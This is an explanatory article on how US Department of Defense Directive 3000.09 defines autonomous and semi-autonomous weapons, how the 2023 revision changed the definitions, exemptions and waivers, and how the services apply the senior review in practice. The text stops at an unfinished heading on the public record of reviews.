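# Who defines an autonomous weapon, and how the definition decides which weapons are reviewed

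## Why does the definition decide which weapons are reviewed?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can choose a target and use force against it without further human action. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) defines the term in almost those words in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that it first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to get approval from three top department officials before they formally develop certain autonomous weapons, and again before they field them. This senior review is in addition to the checks that every new weapon goes through. A weapon that falls outside the definition never goes to those officials for senior review, however destructive it may be.

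The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to stay "in the loop", though people often think it does. That phrase does not appear in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary the think tank CSIS published before the directive was reissued in 2023. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, was still correcting the same mistake in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

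The definition depends on two verbs, "select" and "engage". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object, person or group for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. With a remotely piloted drone, a pilot watches the video feed, picks out a truck and fires. The aircraft may hold its own altitude, but a person both selects and engages the target. With a homing missile, a person picks out an enemy ship and launches the missile, and a seeker in its nose then steers it to that ship. The Pentagon classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

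The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided gun on warships, counts as autonomous. An incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds to respond, so sailors can set the gun to work automatically. Its radar then finds the missile, its computer classifies the missile as a threat, and the gun fires. A sailor can stop the gun, but nobody approves the individual shot. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

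The Pentagon classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence in the current sense to be autonomous, so a gun with a 1980s computer can qualify while a much more advanced machine does not.

### Definition, scope and trigger

People arguing about autonomous weapons tend to confuse three separate rules. The definition determines what counts as an autonomous weapon, the scope rule determines whom a policy binds and which weapons it leaves out, and the trigger determines which of the remaining weapons must be reviewed. A weapon can meet the definition and still escape senior review, either because the scope rule excludes it or because its intended use doesn't meet the trigger's conditions.

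Once laid, a mine explodes under whatever sets it off, with no operator involved, so on a literal reading it selects and engages a target. Whether the definition covers mines is debatable, but the Pentagon does not have to settle the question, because the scope rule of its 2023 directive excludes them by name. The rule also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and any system that is not a weapon system. The directive binds only organizations within the Pentagon, so it does not apply to the CIA, a police department or an allied army.

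Early laboratory work also falls outside the senior review, Horowitz told reporters in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The review begins at "formal development", which starts at the purchasing checkpoint called Milestone B for a major program and after the preliminary design review for smaller ones. A service can therefore research an autonomous weapon for years before the three officials see it. But it still needs their review before putting a prototype into operational use, because the directive's term "fielding" covers prototypes too.

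The trigger is where most of the sorting happens. Under the 2023 directive, four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the service intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire only at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire at objects to protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
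- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects (a radio-frequency beam that stalls an engine, for instance).

The ship's gun meets the definition and falls within the directive's scope, but the second exemption spares it from review. That exemption depends on how the gun is used. If the Navy wanted the same gun to choose human targets on shore by itself, it would need the three officials' approval, and the directive makes commanders responsible for not using an exempt weapon beyond its exemption. A weapon that closely resembles one the officials have already approved also needs no new review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole process in cases of urgent military need.

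The service that wants a weapon applies these tests first and submits the weapon for review if necessary. A standing working group of Pentagon officials advises on whether the weapon needs review when the service asks. The service must also document any claim to an exemption. This may be why the directive's critics have worried less about the definition than about the reviews and waivers that follow. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, described the directive's scope as broad and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

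### What the label switches on

Senior review is only one of the consequences that can follow from a definition, and each has its own trigger.

| Oversight | Which weapons switch it on | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Autonomous weapon systems outside the four exemptions | The 2023 directive |
| Testing duties | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems alike | The 2023 directive |
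| Reports to Congress | "Lethal autonomous weapon systems" that the United States approves or deploys, each year through 2029 | The defense policy act for fiscal year 2025 |
| Export control | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, under procedures that already govern arms transfers | The 2023 directive, which points to older rules |
| Treaty limits | Whatever a treaty might describe; no treaty specific to autonomous weapons is yet in force | States negotiating at the United Nations |

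Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous matters most for senior review. It makes little difference for testing and exports, because both kinds must go through realistic trials against an adversary who adapts, and both need clearance before a sale abroad.

Congress asked for reports on *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, a term with no entry in the 2023 directive's glossary. The Congressional Research Service treats the term as equivalent to "autonomous weapon systems", but it puts operator-supervised weapons in a separate category, whereas the glossary counts them as autonomous weapons. A report could therefore omit the ship's gun if it followed the Service's reading, or include it if it followed the glossary. Congress also receives notice of any waiver and, within 30 days, of any change to the directive.

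Anyone who authorizes or operates a weapon must obey the law of war, whether or not the weapon is defined as autonomous. A Pentagon lawyer must also check that a new weapon is lawful before a service acquires it. This legal review covers remotely piloted drones, homing missiles and ships' guns alike. A weapon that falls outside the definition of autonomy still needs the legal review, but it doesn't need review by the three officials.

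What legal review does depend on is whether the thing is a weapon, or part of one. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points to a side effect of the wording that states at the United Nations agreed in September 2026: a sensor might become part of a weapon system merely because it is capable of feeding data into the targeting. It could then need a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty provision under which member states check new weapons for legality. (The United States has not ratified that treaty and reviews weapons under its own rules.)

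### Who writes the definitions

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time and, Horowitz told Breaking Defense, must reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years. The President can order a rewrite, as Donald Trump did in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. Congress can put a definition or a review process into a statute, which no directive can override. A Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the 2023 review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). States at the United Nations can write a common description into a treaty, but they work by consensus, so any one of them can block the text, and a treaty binds only the states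 that join it. Companies can write contracts that bar customers from using their products in certain weapons, and can define those weapons themselves. But the June memorandum requires agencies to drop AI suppliers that repeatedly limit government use, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Courts decide what a statute means, and since 2024 they no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable.

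These actors want definitions for different purposes. A Pentagon official needs to know which weapons to send to senior officials for review, a diplomat needs a description that dozens of governments can accept, and an AI company wants to know what its engineers are refusing to build. Their wordings therefore differ, and problems start when someone takes a definition written for one purpose and uses it for another.

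### Too broad, too narrow

A definition can be too broad. Without its exemptions, the Pentagon's definition covers the Navy's missile-defense gun and the Army's Patriot air-defense missile, both of which the United States fielded in the 1980s. It arguably also covers the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars, as Noah Tan notes in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The broad definition works for the Pentagon because the exemptions spare the defensive systems from review. A treaty that banned everything under the definition, with no exemptions, would prohibit the guns that navies rely on to stop missiles, and governments that own such guns would not sign it.

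The opposite mistake is to call a weapon autonomous only if it decides entirely by itself whom to kill and when. No one is known to have fielded such a weapon, so a government could promise never to build one without changing its arsenal, and the promise would not cover weapons already in use. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that flew into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said. Manufacturers have reasons to talk up their products, but if his account is accurate, people chose the area and the drones chose the victims. That makes the drones autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, though they fall well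 short of deciding entirely by themselves whom to kill and when.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also worked on these policies at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that a yes-or-no definition misleads wherever it draws the line, because autonomy is a matter of degree. The degree is how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and it depends partly on the technology and partly on the choices of the people who use it. Horowitz and Kahn want lawmakers to ask "How autonomous is it?" They say the definition problem contributed to this year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", the Pentagon spoke of "autonomous weapon systems", and the two terms do not cover the same machines.

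The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, shows why a definition should consider how people use a weapon. Tan, in Just Security, reports that it can carry out a whole mission by itself, from search to strike. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. So the drone is semi-autonomous as its users run it, but a change in procedure might make it autonomous. The hardware would stay the same, so an inspector could not tell which it was by taking it apart.

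The argument that autonomy is a matter of degree is persuasive as description, but the review process still needs a cut-off. A weapon either goes to the three officials or does not, and without a cut-off each service would decide for itself how much autonomy is enough to report. The 2023 directive combines a yes-or-no definition with exemptions that track degree fairly well. The exemptions depend on whether an operator is watching, whether the target is a person or a thing, and whether the weapon is defending something. Horowitz and Kahn criticize the Senate's draft bill, which has dozens of pages of detailed rules, but they helped run the directive's system and could be expected to prefer it.

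They also point out that some militaries now use AI to recommend targets to commanders, who decide whether to pass them on to the people operating the weapons. This software is not a weapon system, so no scale of weapon autonomy would capture it. The 2023 directive does not apply to it either, so it never comes up for senior review, even if a commander accepts every recommendation. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Jordan Schneider's interview with Horowitz, the two treated generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones.

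## How does the Pentagon define an autonomous weapon, and what changed in 2023?

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version while holding the same post. The 2023 version hardly changed the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it explains a phrase that separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons, exempts more defensive weapons from senior review, and drops an old rule about armed drones that lose contact with their operators. It is still the latest version the Pentagon has published, although the President ordered an update in June 2026.

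### The definitions

The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 glossary had "a human operator". Dropping "human" made no difference, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 version, wrote in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that there was no need to worry about "bots controlling bots".

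An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. The 2012 version defined the category the same way but called it "human-supervised".

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under both versions, it can still find and track possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact. It remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets it engages.

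The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if someone *intends* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone like Anduril's Altius, which can hunt alone but whose operators reportedly approve each strike, meets both definitions on a literal reading. The 2023 version resolves this by intention, exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which the service intends it to act autonomously. That is workable, but the classification then depends on a statement by the service that wants the weapon.

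In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States argued that a definition based on "levels" of autonomy or technical criteria could become obsolete as the technology advances. In its view, the legally relevant factors are how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do.

Neither glossary defines "engage". Both define target selection, but the 2012 glossary calls it the "determination" that a weapon should engage a target, while the 2023 glossary calls it the "identification" of a target for engagement. Identification sounds more like recognition than decision, so the newer wording arguably makes it harder to claim that a machine that recognized a vehicle and attacked it had not "selected" it. But a semi-autonomous weapon may identify *potential* targets, so the definition still depends heavily on the words "for engagement". Scharre did not comment on this change, and the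 drafters may not have meant much by it.

### Homing missiles and target groups

Both versions class "fire and forget" munitions, which need no guidance from the operator after launch, as semi-autonomous. This is easy to accept when the missile locks onto its target before launch, because the operator can see what it has locked onto, but harder when the missile locks on afterwards.

Suppose a pilot's radar shows an enemy ship far beyond the range of the missile's seeker. The pilot launches the missile toward the place where the ship should be. The seeker stays off for most of the flight, then switches on near the expected position, and the missile attacks a ship it finds within its field of view, which the directive calls the "acquisition basket". The missile may be unable to tell whether this is the ship the pilot picked. Under both glossaries it is still semi-autonomous if its users rely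 on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only selected targets when the seeker switches on.

The pilot's timing and aim therefore count as selecting the target, even though the missile's seeker finds it. Neither version sets a minimum for the probability. If the missile turned toward a passing ferry, the Pentagon would call that an "unintended engagement", but that would not make the missile an autonomous weapon. Without this allowance, many missiles already in service would probably have met the definition.

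The semi-autonomous definition also covers weapons that engage "specific target groups", a phrase the 2012 version did not define. A service could have argued that all the enemy's tanks in a valley, or all tanks of one model, were a specific group. The 2023 glossary defines the term as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, and excludes general classes of targets and types such as one model of tank. The same drone is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator sends it to destroy a particular column of tanks, and an autonomous one when sent to destroy any tank of a given model. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

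The definition does not settle every case. Tan, in Just Security, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The glossary has no rule on how long a group remains a group, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one and whether they would still be attacking the group the operator selected. Another provision requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. That would limit the swarm's search, but it would not determine whether the swarm was still semi-autonomous.

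### The 2023 test, step by step

A service that wants a new weapon, or wants to modify an old one, can work through the 2023 directive in this order:

1. Check that the thing is a weapon system at all. For the meaning of "weapon system", the glossary refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms.
2. Check the exclusions, such as those for mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. An excluded item needs no senior review, even if it acts alone.
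3. Check every mode of operation. If the service does not intend any mode to select and engage targets alone, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt. If it has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, the test continues.
4. Check the other three exemptions, two for operator-supervised defensive weapons and one for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.
5. Check earlier approvals. The weapon needs no new review if it does not differ substantially from one that the senior officials have already approved for the same stage.
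6. Submit any remaining weapon to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy before formal development, and submit it again before fielding.

A flow chart in the directive covers steps 3 to 6 and ends in one of two boxes. In one, the service proceeds under the ordinary purchasing rules, and the other reads "Do not develop or field the system."

The exclusions are mostly the same as in 2012. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon explained that it excluded cyber systems because other policies already govern them and it saw no need to add a requirement. The exclusion for unarmed platforms, which covered only uncrewed ones in 2012, now covers crewed ones too. The explicit exclusion of systems "that are not weapon systems" is also new.

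Before formal development, a weapon under review needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. In the 2012 version, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had the Vice Chairman's role, and a single under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics had the role now divided between two. The Pentagon split that under secretary's office in 2018.

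Before development, the officials look at the design and the plans. They verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment;
- the weapon will finish its attacks within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask for more input;
- the design and the planned use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets;
- the service has a testing plan that includes what an enemy might do;
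- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before a weapon is fielded, testing must have shown that the service can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behavior. Operators must have training that covers the limits of the weapon's autonomy, and the service must have a way to notice when changed conditions could make the weapon fail. Lawyers must also have finished the full legal review.

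Several of these checks are new. The 2012 version limited engagements in time but did not mention geography, and it had no separate check on risks to non-targets. Scharre takes the limits on time and area to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without limits. That is probably the firmest restriction in the directive, although the limits depend on the commander's intentions and the directive does not specify a number of hours or square miles.

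#### Modified weapons

The 2012 directive had no specific rule about updates to already approved weapons. Under the 2023 version, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval. A weapon also needs review if a modification makes it autonomous, unless an exemption applies. Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, stresses that this holds even for systems in use for years.

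The rule matters because a software update can change what a weapon does without changing its hardware. But the directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether retraining a target-recognition program on new images would count. The military service makes the first judgment.

#### Paperwork and advice

Under the 2012 version, a weapon could pass through the purchasing process without anyone asking whether it needed senior review. Scharre, who helped write that version, conceded that there was "no box to check". The 2023 version instructs the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that purchasing guidance requires any service relying on an exemption to document this before formal development and again before fielding, whichever purchasing route it uses. No provision requires the service to send this record to the reviewing officials or to publish it.

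The new working group is meant to solve a related problem, which is that the services did not know whom to ask. Its members come from the offices of the reviewing officials, the Pentagon's lawyers, its testing and AI offices, and the Joint Staff. They must be federal employees or serving military personnel, not contractors. The group also supports the officials during a review but has no vote.

#### The waiver

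The 2023 version of the directive changed who can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for an urgent-need waiver. The 2012 text let the under secretaries for policy and acquisition "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs request one. The 2023 text lists four officials joined by "or", and Scharre points out that, in theory, one of them can ask without the others' agreement. He describes the waiver as an escape clause from the approval process. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

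The 2023 version still requires the services to carry out a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify, although it drops the 2012 statement that a waiver could not remove this requirement. The 2023 waiver covers only the senior review provisions. The Deputy Secretary can now waive the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete, but cannot waive the legal review itself or the testing requirements.

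### Defensive weapons that no longer need review

In 2012, the exemption for defensive weapons let a supervised system select and engage targets by itself "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version instead limits the exemption to "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. Scharre thinks the substance is the same, and gives aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples of what the weapon may attack. An aircraft with a pilot in it is materiel, so an exempt weapon can still kill people as long as its target is the equipment.

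The 2023 version also exempts more weapons. The 2012 exemption covered supervised weapons defending a crewed installation or, from on board, a crewed platform such as a ship. Scharre explains that this kept people near the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version adds "networked defense", in which the weapon may be somewhere else and protect the base or ship through a data link, so if the link fails, there may be nobody close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

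The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new. Under the old version, a service that wanted to put a supervised missile-defense system on an uncrewed ship needed senior approval, and now it does not. The new exemption is also looser than the one for weapons that defend people, which covers only local defense against sudden or massed attacks. Scharre found it interesting that the new exemption has no such condition. An operator must still be able to intervene, but "defending" could be interpreted broadly, especially for a robot boat on patrol far from any friendly crew.

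### Drones that lose contact with their operators

The 2012 directive exempted semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, but it set a design requirement for those on uncrewed platforms. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon could not "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. For example, if an operator selected a truck and jamming then cut the link to the drone, the drone could still attack that truck but could not choose and attack another.

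According to Tan in Just Security, operators in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields chose the target groups on their screens, and the drones could then correct their course after losing the radio signal and pick out targets with onboard computer vision. The directive does not bind Ukraine, but such a drone would meet the 2012 condition as long as it hit only aircraft in the group its operator had chosen.

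The 2023 directive does not contain this rule. Some of its other provisions cover part of the same ground:

- A drone that a service designs to hunt for new targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies.
- A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended must end it or get more input from the operator. When the link is dead, ending it is the only choice left.
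- The glossary lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures.
- Commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption without specific approval.

The 2012 condition concerned how designers built the weapon, while the 2023 exemption concerns how the service intends it to work. The difference matters if a software flaw lets a jammed drone attack new targets when nobody intended it to. That drone would have failed the 2012 condition. Under the 2023 version it would still qualify as semi-autonomous, and the flaw would be handled in testing rather than senior review.

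Scharre did not comment on the deletion. Horowitz has written that the war in Ukraine showed why militaries need AI-enabled weapons when jamming disrupts remotely piloted ones, and he gives this as part of the background to the update. It is unclear whether this also explains the deletion.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who might intervene | "A human operator" | "An operator", whom the glossary defines as a person |
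| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group; a class or type of target does not count |
| Targets of exempt defensive weapons | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Location of exempt defensive weapons | At the installation or on board the platform | Also elsewhere, through a network |
| Defense of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior review | Exempt if an operator supervises |
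| Lost communications | Explicit design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No explicit rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Modified weapons | No specific rule | New review after substantial changes |
| Record of exemptions | None required | Required before development and before fielding |
| Request for a waiver | Officials joined by "and" | Any one of four officials |

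### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement applies to every weapon within the directive's scope, including those exempt from senior review. Neither version defines the phrase. Scharre wrote that changing the phrase would have been very significant, because American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it.

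The Pentagon deliberately left the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" open. *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, from April 2016, explains why the U.S. delegation to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, preferred the phrase. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The delegation argued that people shape what a weapon does throughout its development and use, not only when deciding to engage a target. A 2018 U.S. working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, called "appropriate" a "flexible term" in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The paper also described the requirement as "a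 deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make targeting decisions by program, so the phrase does not ban machines from choosing targets.

Horowitz uses several cases to explain how human judgment can be present when nobody approves the individual shot. A commander authorizes the use of the Navy's missile-defense gun to protect the ship, and a sailor switches it to automatic mode. For a future missile that looks for its target with computer vision, a commander would authorize the use of force and an operator would decide to launch, after which nobody could call the missile back. If a later generation of the Air Force's planned drone wingmen were ordered to attack enemy bombers in a war zone, the commander who sent them would be responsible for what they hit.

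Horowitz concedes that an autonomous tank is a harder case because it would meet so many different situations and targets on the ground. He expects such a tank to need close human oversight and a narrow mission. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, such as the open sea, than in a town.

At the UN talks, the think tank CNAS (2016) offered a more concrete minimum for human involvement. People need enough information about the weapon, the target and the context, and enough time, to make an informed decision that an attack is lawful. They must also remain able to decide when the weapon is no longer appropriate and the attacks should stop. CNAS added that people need not watch the weapon in real time, just as they do not with cruise missiles.

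The Pentagon's case for a flexible standard is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a tank in a town would make a ship's gun useless, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether a weapon meets such a standard. According to Horowitz, a decision made well before the weapon meets its target can be enough, and the directive doesn't limit how long before. The limits on time and area are therefore important in practice, because a tester can measure whether a weapon stayed within them.

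### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

People have mistaken the directive for a ban almost since it appeared. Kahn recalls that Human Rights Watch described the 2012 version as "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". Its ten-year lifespan, which all Pentagon directives have, contributed to the confusion. Some Pentagon leaders made the same mistake but drew the opposite political conclusion, treating the review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

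The 2012 wording probably added to the confusion, because it listed what semi-autonomous, supervised and non-lethal weapons "may be used" to do, which reads like a list of permissions with everything else forbidden. Only the next paragraph explained that other weapons could go ahead with senior approval. The 2023 version presents the list as weapons that do not need the review. On the day of its release, Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The reviewing officials can still stop a particular weapon by refusing to approve it.

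The directive does not require a human in the loop, but the belief that it does is just as persistent. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". "He is simply wrong", CSIS commented. Horowitz writes that the drafters of the 2023 version intentionally left the phrase out because it suggests constant supervision that even conventional weapons do not have. The one exception he names in American policy is the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which keeps a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons.

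The senior review shows that the policy does not require a person to approve every attack. If it did, no weapon that met the definition of autonomous would be allowed, and the senior officials would have nothing to review.

Even so, the Pentagon repeated the claim in June 2026. A department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that, according to the directive, the use of autonomous capabilities has always had a human operator "in the loop". The directive contains no such statement. The most charitable reading is that the official meant a wider loop, in which somebody always orders the mission and is responsible for it. Horowitz accepts that this is true, and the official added that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. But it is equally true of an artillery shell, so the public can't learn from it who or what chooses the target.

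### Human Rights Watch and the drafters

Human Rights Watch reviewed the 2023 version with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and called it an "inadequate response" to the risks. They want governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The directive prohibits neither. A service can build an autonomous weapon that targets people if the senior officials approve it or the Deputy Secretary waives their review.

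The drafters do not dispute any of this, but they think it is the right policy. Horowitz objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" because many precision-guided weapons already in use do not meet the level of supervision it implies. He argues that a separate ban is unnecessary because a weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail the legal review. He also expects that a service would find it far easier to prove that a weapon can recognize ships or aircraft than that it can tell a combatant from a civilian. The directive does not guarantee that reviewers would judge the evidence this way.

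Human Rights Watch also objected to changes in wording, and an unnamed Pentagon official answered several of these objections at a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023. The 2012 version warned of "loss of control" of a weapon to unauthorized parties, while the new one refers to them "interfering with" its operation. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep "control" because the word covers both a mental judgment and a physical act. The official replied that the change was for technical accuracy and that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The official also said the Pentagon replaced "shall" with "will" throughout to follow its style guide.

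The dispute over "unintended engagement" is more substantial, because preventing such engagements is the directive's stated purpose. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that the operators had not meant to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out indirect harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that later hurts people. The official said the aim was to broaden the definition, and it is broader in one respect, since firing at the wrong target now counts even if the shot misses and damages nothing. Human Rights Watch's concern also has some merit, but the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so less is lost than the group suggests.

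Scharre agrees with the critics about one change, the wording of the testing requirement. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, and the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence". Scharre calls the new wording softer, and Human Rights Watch calls it weaker. It is more realistic, because no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail, but it also leaves someone in the Pentagon to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

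In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023), Michael Klare saw the whole revision as an attempt to make it easier to add such weapons to the arsenal. Horowitz would hardly consider that a criticism, since he has complained that myths about the directive hold back the Pentagon's use of autonomy and wants them corrected for that reason. Scharre emphasizes that clearer rules also make a weapon that needs review less likely to escape it. Outsiders can't easily find out which effect is stronger. At the January briefing, the official declined to comment on individual systems when asked whether any weapon had gone through the review.

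## How has the Pentagon's review worked in practice?

For the directive's first ten years, Pentagon officials said that no weapon had gone through senior review. Since January 2023 they have declined to say whether any has. No official has publicly named a weapon that reviewers approved or refused, or one that received a waiver. This may be partly because the office that wants a weapon is also the first to decide whether it needs review.

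### Who applies the definition first

Each military service develops weapons through program offices, which manage a weapon from design to purchase. Suppose an Army program office is developing a drone that circles over an area, finds vehicles with its camera and dives on one of them. If the plans say that a soldier will approve each target, the office can call the drone semi-autonomous, and the three senior officials do not review it. If the plans let the drone choose a vehicle by itself when the enemy jams its radio link, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs their approval, even if the camera, software and explosive are identical in both cases.

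Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the services must submit any autonomous weapon "for which approval is required", but they have to work out which weapons those are. The answer depends on the service's intentions, and the program office writes the documents that record them. An office that needs a drone quickly has an interest in the answer. Human Rights Watch asked for more clarity about who decides when a weapon needs review.

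Several people could catch a wrong classification, but the directive doesn't make it anyone's job to look for one. It says the service "should" document an exemption, which is weaker than the "will" used in most of its other requirements. The record would help a later auditor, but nobody outside the service has to agree with it when it is written.

The working group on autonomous weapons advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Horowitz described the group as "a clearing house" for people who are unsure about their system. A program office that is sure its drone is semi-autonomous, rightly or wrongly, has no reason to ask.

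The Pentagon's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, gives guidance on major legal questions about autonomy and coordinates the legal review of weapons that a military service submits for senior review. For any other weapon, the service arranges the legal review. The lawyers check whether the weapon is lawful, and because the directive is department policy rather than a statute, they would not necessarily notice that a weapon had been wrongly exempted from senior review.

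Testers may be best placed to notice that a weapon has been misclassified, because they watch what it does. The Pentagon's director of operational testing approves the test plans for its largest programs. After a software change, testers must look for new behavior in the weapon. If a supposedly semi-autonomous drone attacked a target nobody had chosen, they would probably see it, but the directive does not require them to report it to the reviewing officials.

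The harder the review is, the more tempting it is to avoid, and people who know the policy disagree about how hard it is. Horowitz calls it a "simple checklist" based on existing rules. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, described it in the 2022 CSIS commentary as "incredibly rigorous", and took the fact that nobody had attempted it as the strongest proof. Allen's own examples also support an innocent explanation for why nobody had attempted it, which is at least as plausible as evasion. General Mike Murray, who then led the Army command responsible for future weapons, said in April 2021 that a human had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against a person, and that he thought this was well within current policy. Officers who believed this would have required a human decision in their weapons from the start, so the weapons would never have needed the review.

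Officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects the watchdog surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets. The guidelines are separate from senior review, but the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles, and the services are responsible for applying them too.

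### The public record of reviews and waivers

The main public statements about the review are these:

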